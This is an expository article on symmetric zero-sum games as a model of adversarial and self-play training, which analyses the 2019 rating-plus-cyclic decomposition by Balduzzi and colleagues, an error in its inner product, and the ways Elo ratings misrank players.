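# Symmetric zero-sum games as a model of adversarial training, and the 2019 analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues

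## Games between trained agents, and the antisymmetric payoff function

A symmetric zero-sum game is a contest between two players who choose from the same set of options and in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example. Chess, Go and poker also qualify if each player takes a turn in each seat. Researchers in artificial intelligence use such games as a model of adversarial training, in which a learning program (called an agent, and usually a neural network) improves by playing against other agents or copies of itself. Programs trained this way have reached expert level in backgammon and surpassed humans in Go and chess. More recently, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had a small language model play noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game against itself, and the model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks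 rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), by Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, models this sort of training mathematically. It describes a contest by a single function that takes two agents and returns a number, which is positive if the first agent tends to win and negative if it tends to lose. Swapping the agents flips the sign.

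Balduzzi and colleagues started from the difficulty of defining improvement for agents that learn by competing. An agent that learns to recognise images can be scored on a fixed test, but a competing agent's score depends on its opponent. As they put it, "we want agents to increase in strength, but against whom is unclear".

This difficulty occurs in practice. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a simulated computer's memory. They evolved some of the programs against a single fixed opponent each. Together, these programs beat or matched 283 of 294 human-written programs. Each was good against the opponent it trained on, but alone it beat only about 28% of the human-written programs.

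If agents could be ranked so that each beat everyone below it, an agent that beat a strong opponent would also beat the weaker ones. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ranking, because paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper. A chain like this, where each member beats the next and the last beats the first, is called a strategic cycle, and no member of it is best.

### The payoff function

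A game is zero-sum if the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) defines a game as symmetric if the players have the same strategies and the same payoff function, so that a player's result depends on what the others play and not on who they are. Neither property implies the other. The prisoner's dilemma is symmetric but not zero-sum, because both prisoners can lose. A penalty kick is zero-sum but not symmetric, because the kicker and the goalkeeper have different strategies.

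Put the two together and the sign flip appears. Write φ(v, w) for the payoff to a player who uses v against an opponent who uses w. By symmetry the opponent's payoff is φ(w, v). Because the game is zero-sum, the opponent's payoff is also −φ(v, w). Hence

φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v).

Mathematicians call a function with this property antisymmetric, or skew-symmetric. For rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the payoffs to the row player are:

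| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Balduzzi and colleagues extend this to a set W of trained agents, each described by, say, the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts). A functional-form game is an antisymmetric function φ that assigns a real number to every pair of agents in W. Agent v beats w if φ(v, w) is positive, loses if it is negative, and ties if it is zero.

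Each strategy in this game is a whole agent. In chess, for example, a strategy is a complete network, with everything it would do in every position, rather than a single move or opening. This leaves far fewer things to study, because there are far fewer agents than actions. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, make this comparison for the video game StarCraft, which offers about 10^26 possible actions at each moment, while the project that mastered it trained some hundreds of networks. It is easy to write down a table of a few hundred networks, but impossible to write down one of all the actions.

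A limitation of φ is that it records only results. Balduzzi and colleagues openly accept this and call it a strict form of behaviourism. The model treats two networks with different weights as the same agent if they get identical results against every opponent.

The definition of φ includes the network's architecture as well as the rules, so chess between small networks and chess between large ones are different games. Even when the rules stay the same, the architecture can determine whether an unbeatable agent exists, as rock-paper-scissors shows. If each network can produce only one fixed throw, W contains three kinds of agent, and each loses to another. Allowing networks to output probabilities adds an agent to W that makes each throw a third of the time, and no opponent beats that agent on average.

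In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) later asked what it means in general to solve a game with neural networks. They proved that in a large class of games a single pair of networks can come close to an equilibrium between players of limited capacity, so what counts as a solution depends on what the networks can represent.

The payoffs usually come from win rates. Let P be the probability that v beats w. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest setting φ(v, w) to either P − 1/2 or the log odds, log(P / (1 − P)).

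| P | P − 1/2 | log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.60 |

Subtracting a half from the win probability and taking its log-odds give the same winner in each pairing but different margins, which can reverse a ranking based on average payoffs. Suppose one agent wins 99% of its games against one opponent and 45% against another, while a second agent wins 75% against each. Subtracting a half gives averages of 0.22 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second, so the second ranks higher. With log-odds, the averages are 2.20 and 1.10, so the first ranks much higher. Any method that averages payoffs over opponents, including the split into a rating part and a cyclic part, therefore depends on the choice of scale.

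Draws can break antisymmetry. If v and w each win 40% of their games against each other and draw the rest, P − 1/2 is −0.1 for both. Counting a draw as half a win fixes this. Another option is to use the expected score directly, which *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) lists alongside the two conversions.

### Games with two seats

Most board games are not symmetric, because one player has to move first. The usual remedy is to treat a contest between two strategies as a pair of games, with each strategy moving first once, as Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) do in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2017) describes an older method, which assigns the roles at random with equal probability. The two methods give the same payoff per game on average.

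Suppose v wins 70% of its games against w when v moves first, and w wins 60% when w moves first, with no draws. Moving second, then, v wins 40%. Over both seats v wins (70 + 40)/2 = 55%, so φ(v, w) = 0.05 and φ(w, v) = −0.05. In general, let u(v, w) be the first mover's payoff when v moves first against w. The symmetrised payoff is

φ(v, w) = ½ (u(v, w) − u(w, v)),

and exchanging v and w flips its sign whatever u happens to be. Here u(v, w) is 0.2 and u(w, v) is 0.1, and half the difference is 0.05 again. The average does throw something away. An agent that won 55% from either seat would get the same 0.05, although it would be a rather different player from v.

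The formula works for any u, so it can make any two-player zero-sum game symmetric. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) makes the same point for games with more players. Yet Balduzzi and colleagues leave some important contests out of their model. One is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator network produces, say, images and a discriminator network tries to tell them from real ones. The discriminator's gain is the generator's loss, so the game is zero-sum. But the two networks do different jobs, and Balduzzi and colleagues point out that loading the discriminator's weights into the generator would be meaningless. For the same reason, they set aside much of the literature on co-evolution, including work on predators and prey, hosts and parasites, and setters and solvers of problems.

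This exclusion depends on what one chooses to call an agent, and the algebra does not require it. One could define an agent as a generator together with a discriminator, let two such pairs play each other in both roles, and get an antisymmetric payoff. But the result would lose its natural interpretation, since a generator never has to be a good discriminator. Gidel and colleagues, including Balduzzi, treat GANs as games with two roles and two separate sets of weights.

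Poker and Stratego fall between these cases. The seats differ, but the same player can reasonably learn both. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, made Leduc poker (a tiny poker variant) and Barrage Stratego symmetric by training one network that observes at the start which player it is. They found this more efficient than training two separate populations. Liu and colleagues do the same with a language model whose prompt states its role, and *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) does so for social games.

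Training one network for both roles requires assumptions that playing both seats does not. The network's input must indicate which role it is playing, and the roles must come up equally often, or the average above is the wrong one to use. The textbook construction also lets a player combine any plan for the first seat with any plan for the second. A single network is limited to the combinations that one set of weights can produce, and training that improves its play in one seat may worsen its play in the other. Sharing the network therefore changes both W and the game.

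Unequal seats also disturb learning. If the first player usually wins, a win from that seat is weak evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of results for each game and role, and reward the model only for doing better than that average. Without this correction, their models stopped writing out any reasoning after about 200 training steps. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 336 variants of machine-written games. It also corrects for the seat, because most of its games favour the first player.

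### What follows from the sign flip

An agent always ties with itself, because setting w = v in the definition gives φ(v, v) = −φ(v, v), and so φ(v, v) = 0. An agent's win rate against its current version is therefore 50% throughout training and does not measure progress.

People who train language models by self-play have to work around this. Li and colleagues note that the return averaged over both seats is identically zero, so there is nothing to maximise. They let the model learn from one seat at a time while the copy in the other seat stays fixed, then add the two updates. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that, without such precautions, GRPO can fail to teach strategy. GRPO is a common training algorithm that rewards each output according to how it compares with others in its group. If a single output is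 scored in both roles within one group, it earns some reward r in one role and −r in the other, and the part of the update that should teach strategy is always exactly zero.

A payoff table A records the results among more than two agents. Its entry in row i and column j is the payoff of agent i against agent j. (Balduzzi and colleagues call it the evaluation matrix.) The rock-paper-scissors table above is one example. The diagonal is zero, and every other entry is the negative of the entry across the diagonal, so all the entries sum to zero. This holds for any population, so a league of grandmasters and a league of beginners both average zero when they play among themselves. The sum of a single row can be nonzero, and it measures how well that agent does against this population. In rock-paper-scissors, each row also sums to zero.

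A player can choose an agent at random, using a mixture p that picks agent i with probability p_i. The row vector pA gives the mixture's average payoff against each agent in the table. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite zero-sum game has a value, which is the average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can stop them from exceeding. If the value is V for one player, it is −V for the other. In a symmetric game the two players are in the same position, so V = −V and the value is zero.

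A mixture that secures the value is a Nash equilibrium. In these games, no agent beats such a mixture on average. Balduzzi and colleagues prove this in matrix form, where a mixture p is an equilibrium if every entry of pA is zero or more. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium plays each move a third of the time. Against rock, its rock earns 0, its paper earns 1 and its scissors earns −1, which averages to zero. The average is also zero against paper and scissors.

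At equilibrium, some entries of pA can be positive. McAleer and colleagues study a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option that beats each of the other three by 2/5. The equilibrium puts all its weight on the fourth option, and pA is (2/5, 2/5, 2/5, 0). Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, state the equilibrium condition for symmetric zero-sum games as an equality, with every entry of pA exactly zero. That is correct for the generalised rock-paper-scissors games they analyse, where some equilibrium gives every option positive weight, but it isn't true of all symmetric zero-sum games, since it fails in the four-option game above.

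Exploitability measures how far an agent or a mixture falls short of equilibrium. It is the most that an opponent who knows the agent or mixture can win against it on average. Always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1, since paper wins every time. Half rock and half paper has an exploitability of 1/2, since paper wins half the time and ties otherwise. A third of each has an exploitability of zero, which is the minimum because an opponent can always copy the agent or mixture and tie on average. Published figures differ in scale. McAleer and colleagues average the gains of the two players' best responses, which gives the numbers above, while Perez Nieves and colleagues add them, which gives numbers twice as large.

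A payoff table covers only the agents in it. In a population of only rock and paper, the equilibrium is pure paper, rock looks useless, and no agent can exploit paper. Adding scissors shows that paper's exploitability in the full game was always 1, and that rock is useful because it beats scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that this can always happen. An agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members have not all been found, and without further assumptions about φ, a finite table supports no strong conclusion about the whole game.

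### Training, and what counts as open-ended

When the opponent w is fixed, the payoff φ(v, w) depends only on v, so a learning algorithm can train v to raise it. Balduzzi and colleagues call any routine that does this an oracle. Given an agent v and an opponent w, it returns a new agent that does better than v against w by at least some small margin, if it can find one. The oracle might use gradients, reinforcement learning or evolution, and the theory does not depend on which. An oracle can also train an agent against a mixture of opponents.

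Self-play is the simplest way to choose the opponent. It starts with an agent, uses the oracle to find one that beats it, then finds one that beats that, and so on. This works well when agents can be ranked by strength, because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts as rock becomes paper, then scissors, then rock again, so it makes no overall progress even though each version beats the one before it.

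Self-play here means training an agent against only its current version, but the term is also used more broadly. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes training against past versions. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) observes that successful systems generally play against a large and varied set of old versions as well as the latest one. Evidence against the narrow form does not necessarily count against the broader one.

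Balduzzi and colleagues use "open-ended learning" to mean posing and mastering a sequence of objectives instead of optimising a single fixed one. By that standard self-play is open-ended, since each new agent becomes the next target. Self-play that only cycles through rock, paper and scissors also qualifies, which is presumably why they also want the objectives to be new and useful. Perez Nieves and colleagues use "open-ended" in a more modest sense, to mean that the supply of possible agents may be infinite and that the payoff table keeps growing as training discovers more of them.

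The 2019 paper and the work around it make five main claims, which differ widely in how precise they are and in what evidence could settle them.

1. Every functional-form game is the sum of a rating part, in which the payoff is the difference between two agents' ratings, and a cyclic part, in which every agent's average payoff over all agents is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues state this as a theorem. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the same split to the preferences used in aligning language models.

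2. Self-play fails where cycles are strong, because beating the current version of an agent no longer implies beating the earlier ones.

3. Populations and diversity cure this. Balduzzi and colleagues train a growing population with two variants of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that repeatedly trains a new agent against a mixture of the existing ones. Perez Nieves and colleagues call diversity "critical" wherever strategic cycles exist. The reasoning in *Pick Your Battles* (2021) is that if every strategy beats some opponents and loses to others, only a varied population can do well against whatever it meets.

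4. Real games mix both parts, and cycles thin out among strong players. The 2019 paper has only the remark that few games are purely one thing or the other. The rest comes from Czarnecki and colleagues, who compare real games to a spinning top, with height standing for skill and width for the amount of cycling: wide in the middle, and narrow among both the best players and the worst.

5. Cycles supply an unending series of new objectives, so a game without a best agent can go on teaching its players indefinitely. This is the most ambitious of the five and the least exact. Leibo and colleagues share the hope behind it, that competition can generate its own curriculum, but they also raise the obvious objection. In a game like rock-paper-scissors the same challenges keep coming back, and the curriculum "endlessly chases its own tail".

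## What is proved: splitting a game into a rating part and a cyclic part

The claim that every game splits into a rating part and a cyclic part is the most precise of the five, and its proof takes only a few lines. The proof uses averages over agents, so we must first choose how much weight to give each agent. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that the set W of agents is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and has a probability measure, which supplies the weights. In a finite population, the natural choice is to weight every agent equally.

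Take f(v) to be agent v's average payoff over all opponents:

f(v) = average over w of φ(v, w).

These averages themselves average to zero, because the payoffs in an antisymmetric game cancel. Now treat f as a rating. The difference f(v) − f(w) defines a game of its own, called an additive game. Subtract it from the original payoff and call the remainder ψ:

ψ(v, w) = φ(v, w) − (f(v) − f(w)).

Swapping v and w flips the sign of the right-hand side, so ψ is antisymmetric and is itself a game. Agent v's average payoff in ψ is the average of ψ(v, w) over w. The term φ(v, w) averages to f(v), the term f(v) does not change, and f(w) averages to zero, so the total is f(v) − f(v) + 0 = 0. Every agent therefore averages zero in ψ, which is the 2019 paper's definition of a cyclic game. So φ is the sum of an additive game and a cyclic game, as Theorem 1 of that paper states.

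The split is unique. Suppose φ(v, w) = g(v) − g(w) + χ(v, w), where χ is cyclic. Averaging over w gives f(v) = g(v) − (the average of g). The ratings g and f therefore differ by a constant, which cancels in g(v) − g(w).

The four-option version of rock-paper-scissors from the previous section splits into two simple parts, though other games split less neatly. The fourth option averages 0.3 and each of the others averages −0.1, so in the rating part the fourth option beats each of the others by 0.4 and the others tie among themselves. The cyclic part is ordinary rock-paper-scissors plus a fourth option that ties with everything.

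### Flows on a graph, and a faulty inner product

Mathematicians already had this split for finite tables in combinatorial Hodge theory, which treats a payoff table as a flow on a graph. Each agent is a node, and the payoff A_ij is the amount that flows from i to j. Balduzzi and colleagues trace the split to *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* by Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye (2011) and *Flows and Decompositions of Games* by Candogan, Menache, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011). Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues applied it to tables of results among learning agents in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018).

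The terms gradient, divergence and curl come from vector calculus. The gradient of a list of ratings is the table of their differences. The divergence of a table is the list of its row averages. The curl of three agents i, j and k is the total payoff around the triangle they form, A_ij + A_jk + A_ki. The proof above takes the divergence of a game, then the gradient of the result, and subtracts that gradient from the game.

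In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi and colleagues also give a direct formula for the cyclic part, which makes it easier to picture. For a table of n agents, it is the average curl over every possible third agent:

ψ_ij = (1/n) Σ_k (A_ij + A_jk + A_ki).

If ratings explain all the payoffs, the total around every triangle is zero and the cyclic part vanishes.

The 2019 paper replaces the sums with integrals so that the theorem covers infinitely many networks. The appendix to the preprint contains two slips. One is a wording error, which describes the Hodge decomposition as a split into gradient flows and "curl-free" flows. Gradient flows are already curl-free, because rating differences cancel around a triangle. The cyclic part should be called divergence-free, as it is in the formal statement of the theorem.

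The more serious slip concerns orthogonality. Theorem 1 makes the rating part and the cyclic part orthogonal, which means that their inner product is zero. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two games to get a number, and any game that isn't zero everywhere must give a positive number when multiplied by itself. In the main text of the conference version, Balduzzi and colleagues mention only "a suitably defined inner product". The preprint's appendix defines it as

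⟨φ, ψ⟩ = ∫ φ(v, w) ψ(v′, w′) dv dw dv′ dw′,

with four separate variables. Since φ depends only on v and w, and ψ only on v′ and w′, the integral factors into the total of φ times the total of ψ. Both totals are zero, because both functions are antisymmetric. The formula therefore gives zero for every pair of games, including rock-paper-scissors multiplied by itself. It isn't an inner product, and the printed proof of orthogonality would "work" equally well for any two games at all.

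The ordinary product repairs the proof. It evaluates both games on the same pair of agents:

⟨φ, ψ⟩ = ∫∫ φ(v, w) ψ(v, w) dv dw.

Let φ be additive, with φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w), and let ψ be cyclic. Then

⟨φ, ψ⟩ = ∫ f(v) [∫ ψ(v, w) dw] dv − ∫ f(w) [∫ ψ(v, w) dv] dw.

The bracket after f(v) is v's average payoff in ψ, which is zero. The bracket after f(w) is minus w's average payoff in ψ, which is also zero. So additive games and cyclic games are orthogonal under this inner product. It is presumably the intended one, since it is the continuous version of the sum of A_ij B_ij that *Re-evaluating Evaluation* uses for finite tables. It requires payoffs whose squares have a finite integral, a slightly stronger condition than the one in the 2019 paper. Payoffs of the form P − 1/2 meet this condition because they stay between −1/2 and 1/2.

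The proof of the split uses only averages, so it does not need the inner product. Because the two parts are orthogonal, a game's mean squared payoff equals that of its rating part plus that of its cyclic part, as in Pythagoras's theorem. One can therefore calculate what share of the mean squared payoff comes from the cyclic part. Orthogonality also implies that the rating part is the closest additive game to the original in the least-squares sense.

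### A cyclic part without a cycle

A strategic cycle guarantees a non-zero cyclic part, because no ratings can place each member of a cycle above the next. A finite game that is purely cyclic, and isn't all ties, must contain a strategic cycle. In such a game, any agent that beats another agent must also lose to one. The agent it loses to has therefore won, so it must lose to another agent in turn. Because there are finitely many agents, this chain of losses eventually returns to an agent already visited.

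But most games have both parts, and there the inference fails. A game can have a substantial cyclic part and no strategic cycle.

Take three players whose results follow the Elo model exactly. In this model, the standard one for rating chess players, the log-odds of a win are proportional to the difference between the players' ratings. Player 1 beats player 2 with probability 0.9, player 2 beats player 3 with probability 0.9, and player 1 beats player 3 with probability 81/82. The odds are 9 to 1, 9 to 1 and 81 to 1, and since 9 × 9 = 81, the log-odds add up. Player 1 is plainly the best and player 3 the worst. Yet on the scale P − 1/2 the split looks like this:

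| Pairing | P | P − 1/2 | Rating difference | Cyclic part | Cyclic part in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.296 | 0.104 | 0 |
| 2 against 3 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.296 | 0.104 | 0 |
| 1 against 3 | 0.988 | 0.488 | 0.592 | −0.104 | 0 |

Taken alone, the cyclic part is a small game of rock-paper-scissors in which player 3 beats player 1, but there is no such cycle when they actually play. The cyclic part appears because P − 1/2 can never exceed 0.5, so two wins of 0.4 cannot add up to a win of 0.8. Log-odds have no upper limit, and the cyclic part is exactly zero when they are used instead.

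In this example the cyclic part is only about 6% of the mean squared payoff, but it can be much larger, even when the ranking is clear. If each of 100 ranked agents always beats everyone below it, the cyclic part is about 33% of the mean squared payoff on the scale P − 1/2. Switching to log-odds doesn't help, because the log-odds of a certain win are infinite. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, encounter this problem in real data, where some players have won or lost every game against a particular opponent. They avoid it by fitting predicted win probabilities to the results instead of taking the log-odds of each entry.

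Log-odds don't always give the smaller cyclic part either. If A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.7, and A beats C with probability 0.9, the payoffs on the scale P − 1/2 are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The first two add up to the third, so there is no cyclic part. The log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 2.20, which don't add up this way and leave a cyclic part of about 0.17 for each pair. A figure for how cyclic a game is therefore means little unless the scale is also given.

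### The choice of population

The split also depends on which agents one counts. Balduzzi and colleagues give a table for rock-paper-scissors with two copies of scissors, although they use it to make a different point. It matches the usual rules if its rows stand for paper, rock, scissors and scissors:

| | paper | rock | scissors | scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paper | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |
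| rock | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| scissors | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| scissors | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one copy each of rock, paper and scissors, all the ratings are zero and the game is purely cyclic. If scissors is duplicated, rock's rating becomes 0.25, paper's becomes −0.25, and both copies of scissors stay at 0. The rating part then makes up 10% of the game. Rock has the top rating because there are more copies of scissors for it to beat. Going by the ratings, rock should beat paper by 0.5, but it loses by 1, and the cyclic part accounts for the difference of 1.5.

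More copies of scissors distort the ratings further, and with ten copies, rock's rating is 0.75. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi and colleagues point out that Elo ratings have the same weakness, and that it matters in training methods that use ratings to choose which agents to keep. An agent's rating could rise simply because the population filled up with copies of an opponent it beats.

For neural networks, the problem goes beyond accidental duplicates, because the payoff function φ doesn't come with a probability measure and someone has to choose one. Spreading the weight evenly over all possible settings of a network would fill the population with networks that play more or less at random. Counting only the agents that a training run produced gives a different population and different ratings. Theorem 1 holds for every such choice, but f depends on the choice. Changing the weights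 can also stop a cyclic game from being cyclic, as adding a copy of scissors does to rock-paper-scissors, but an additive game stays additive under any weights.

In 2018, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed a remedy called Nash averaging. It weights opponents by a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table instead of equally, choosing the most evenly spread equilibrium if there are several. In the table above, this gives paper and rock a third each and each copy of scissors a sixth, and every rating returns to zero. Adding copies then has no effect. But the method ignores any opponent that gets no weight in the equilibrium. On the ladder of 100 agents, all the weight goes to the top agent, which always beats everyone else, so the second-best agent and the worst get the same rating.

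### Additive, monotonic and cycle-free games

Much of the confusion in this literature arises because different authors use "transitive" to mean different things. There are three properties to distinguish.

- A game is additive if its payoff is a difference of ratings, f(v) − f(w).
- It is monotonic if its payoff is an increasing function of a rating difference, σ(f(v) − f(w)). The Elo model on the scale P − 1/2 is an example.
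- It is cycle-free if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.

Every additive game is monotonic, and every monotonic game is cycle-free. Neither converse holds. The game between the three Elo players above is monotonic but not additive on the scale P − 1/2. If σ is strictly increasing, inverting it always makes a monotonic game additive, as taking log-odds does for Elo, so the game's cyclic part results from the choice of scale.

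In some cycle-free games, no rescaling of the payoffs removes the cyclic part. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of such games with three players. Player 1 beats each of the others with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ, where γ and δ are both above one half, so there is no strategic cycle. The game is not monotonic, because player 1's identical results against players 2 and 3 would then force those two to have equal ratings, and they would have to tie. On any scale, when the payoffs are summed around the triangle, those from player 1's two wins cancel and the payoff from player 2's win remains, so the cyclic part is never zero.

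Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, compare some of the competing definitions. The main ones are these:

| Work | "Transitive" | "Cyclic" |
|---|---|---|
| Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019 | additive | every agent's average payoff is zero |
| Bertrand and colleagues | cycle-free | a single strategic cycle passes through every player ("fully cyclic") |
| Vadori and Savani | cycle-free | a single strategic cycle passes through every player |

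The game with γ and δ is cycle-free but not monotonic, so Vadori and Savani are not quite right when they add that the 2019 paper uses "monotonic" for what they call transitive.

A game can also be cyclic in either sense without being cyclic in the other. If rock beats scissors by 1, scissors beats paper by 0.5 and paper beats rock by 0.2, a cycle passes through all three. But rock averages about 0.27, and the 2019 sense requires every average to be zero. If we instead combine two separate sets of rock, paper and scissors with equal wins, and every throw in one set ties with every throw in the other, all six averages are zero but no cycle passes through all six.

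Bertrand and colleagues use "transitive" in yet another sense, which affects how to read their title. They call a measured game transitive if the largest component in their own decomposition of it has no cycles. They find that chess and StarCraft are transitive in this sense, but the smaller components of these games may still contain cycles.

### When Elo ratings put the wrong player on top

Elo ratings are based on the assumption that log-odds are additive, so they work badly for rock-paper-scissors. All three throws get the same rating, and the predicted result of every pairing is 50%. Less obviously, Elo ratings can also fail in a game with no cycles.

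After each game, the Elo system changes a player's rating in proportion to the actual score minus the predicted score, usually with a factor of 16 or 32 points. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi and colleagues show that if everyone plays everyone equally often, the ratings settle where each player's predicted total score equals the actual total. A higher rating always means a higher predicted total, so Elo ranks the players in a full round robin by their average scores.

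When γ = 0.55 and δ = 0.95 in the game of Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 wins 55% of its games against each opponent. Player 2 wins 45% against player 1 and 95% against player 3, an average of 70%. Player 2's fitted Elo rating is about 77 points higher than player 1's, which implies that player 2 should win 61% of their games, but it wins 45%. Elo wrongly rates player 2 above player 1 whenever player 2's margin over player 3, δ − 1/2, is more than three times player 1's margin over each opponent, γ − 1/2.

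Whether this is a failure depends on what the ratings are for. Player 2 really would come first in a round robin among these three. But Elo ratings are also used to predict who will win a given match, and their prediction is wrong for the match between players 1 and 2.

Vadori and Savani's work bounds how uneven the margins can be before average payoffs might rank players in the wrong order. Suppose i beats j in a cycle-free game with n players and no ties. Against each of the n − 2 other players, i's payoff can fall short of j's by at most the difference between the largest and smallest winning margins in the table. Adding up these shortfalls and setting them against i's win over j shows that i must have the higher average if the largest margin is less than n/(n − 2) times the smallest. For three players the factor is 3, exactly the threshold in the example. For 100 players it is about 1.02,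 so in a large population the guarantee covers only games in which all wins have nearly the same margin. Average payoffs will still give the right order in many other games, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

Actual cycles also cause errors in Elo predictions. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs, seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a program called Zen. Three of the programs formed a cycle. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended model called mElo predicted the right favourite in all three. It gives each program two numbers in addition to its rating, to describe cyclic interactions, so a closer fit was to be expected.

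So far, every pair of players has met equally often. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, let the schedule vary, describing it by the probability that each pair meets. They define ratings as final if the expected change after the next game is zero. They prove that a fixed schedule that connects all the players, directly or through others, has exactly one set of final ratings. They also prove that if the log-odds are not additive, there are always two schedules that lead to different final ratings.

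The proof uses schedules in which only one chain of matches connects any two players. The rating difference between two players must then equal the sum of the log-odds along that chain. If the log-odds are not additive, some pair of players has two possible chains with different sums.

The game with γ = 0.55 and δ = 0.95 shows how much this can matter:

| Who plays whom | Player 1's rating minus player 2's |
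|---|---|
| 1 plays 2, and 2 plays 3 | +35 |
| everyone plays everyone equally | −77 |
| 1 plays 3, and 2 plays 3 | −477 |

The players and their abilities are the same in every row. This requires only that the log-odds not be additive, not that the game have a strategic cycle, despite the paper's title. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that ratings in sports and in the training of learning agents may not be useful measures of skill. That seems too strong for games where the log-odds are nearly additive, because the final ratings vary continuously with the win probabilities and so differ little between schedules in those games. It is a fair warning about comparing ratings from two leagues with different pairings. Their proofs also assume a fixed schedule, whereas many rating systems match players with similar ratings, so the schedule changes as the ratings change.

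### Ratings based only on who beats whom

A decomposition that doesn't start from average margins might avoid this trouble. Bertrand and colleagues write the table of log-odds as a sum of disc games, in which two numbers describe each player. They prove that each component is either cycle-free or fully cyclic, apart from a borderline case, and that at most one is cycle-free. When the main component is cycle-free, they interpret its two numbers as a player's strength and consistency. This orders players 1 and 2 correctly in the family with γ and δ.

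The success doesn't carry over to all cycle-free games. Vadori and Savani constructed this one, with payoffs on the scale 2P − 1:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 3 | −0.99 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.43 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 5 | −0.01 | −0.99 | −0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |

Each player beats every higher-numbered player. Yet the same kind of decomposition, applied directly to this table, produces two components that both contain cycles. In one, player 1 beats 2, 2 beats 5 and 5 beats 1. In the other, player 1 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1. The components must add up to the original table, but an individual component can reverse who wins.

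The split in Theorem 1 does a little better on this table. In a game without ties or cycles, its rating part is never zero, because the best player beats everyone and so has a positive average. But it also gets the order wrong. The averages are 0.204, 0.200, −0.112, 0.108 and −0.400, which puts player 4 above player 3, although player 3 wins about 72% of the games between them.

Vadori and Savani's alternative starts from the signs of the payoffs. Applying an increasing function f with f(−x) = −f(x) to the payoffs changes the margins but not who wins. They squash the payoffs with the function tanh(βx)/β, compute Elo ratings, and then undo the squashing. They prove that for large enough β this "hyperbolic Elo" orders the players correctly in every cycle-free game without ties. This works because all wins count almost equally when β is large. A player's average is then roughly proportional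 to the number of opponents beaten minus the number lost to, which gives the right order in such a game.

Hyperbolic Elo does not preserve the margins. In their four-player example, player 2 beats player 3 in 53% of games. Ordinary Elo ratings imply 35%, while hyperbolic Elo gives just over 50%, which correctly makes player 2 the favorite. But player 1 beats player 2 in 94% of games, where hyperbolic Elo gives 57%, and beats player 4 in 73%, where it gives 100%.

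They go on to define an ordinal potential, a rating whose only job is to predict winners. In a game without ties, such a rating exists exactly when the game is cycle-free:

i beats j if and only if Φ_i > Φ_j.

For other games, Vadori and Savani train a neural network to find ratings that never contradict a result, together with a cyclic part and a set of increasing functions that recover the margins. Two players in the same strategic cycle must then have equal ratings, because any difference would contradict a result somewhere along the cycle. Theorem 1 can, oddly, give a cyclic part to a game with no cycles. Vadori and Savani's split never does, and it gives a fully cyclic game no rating part.

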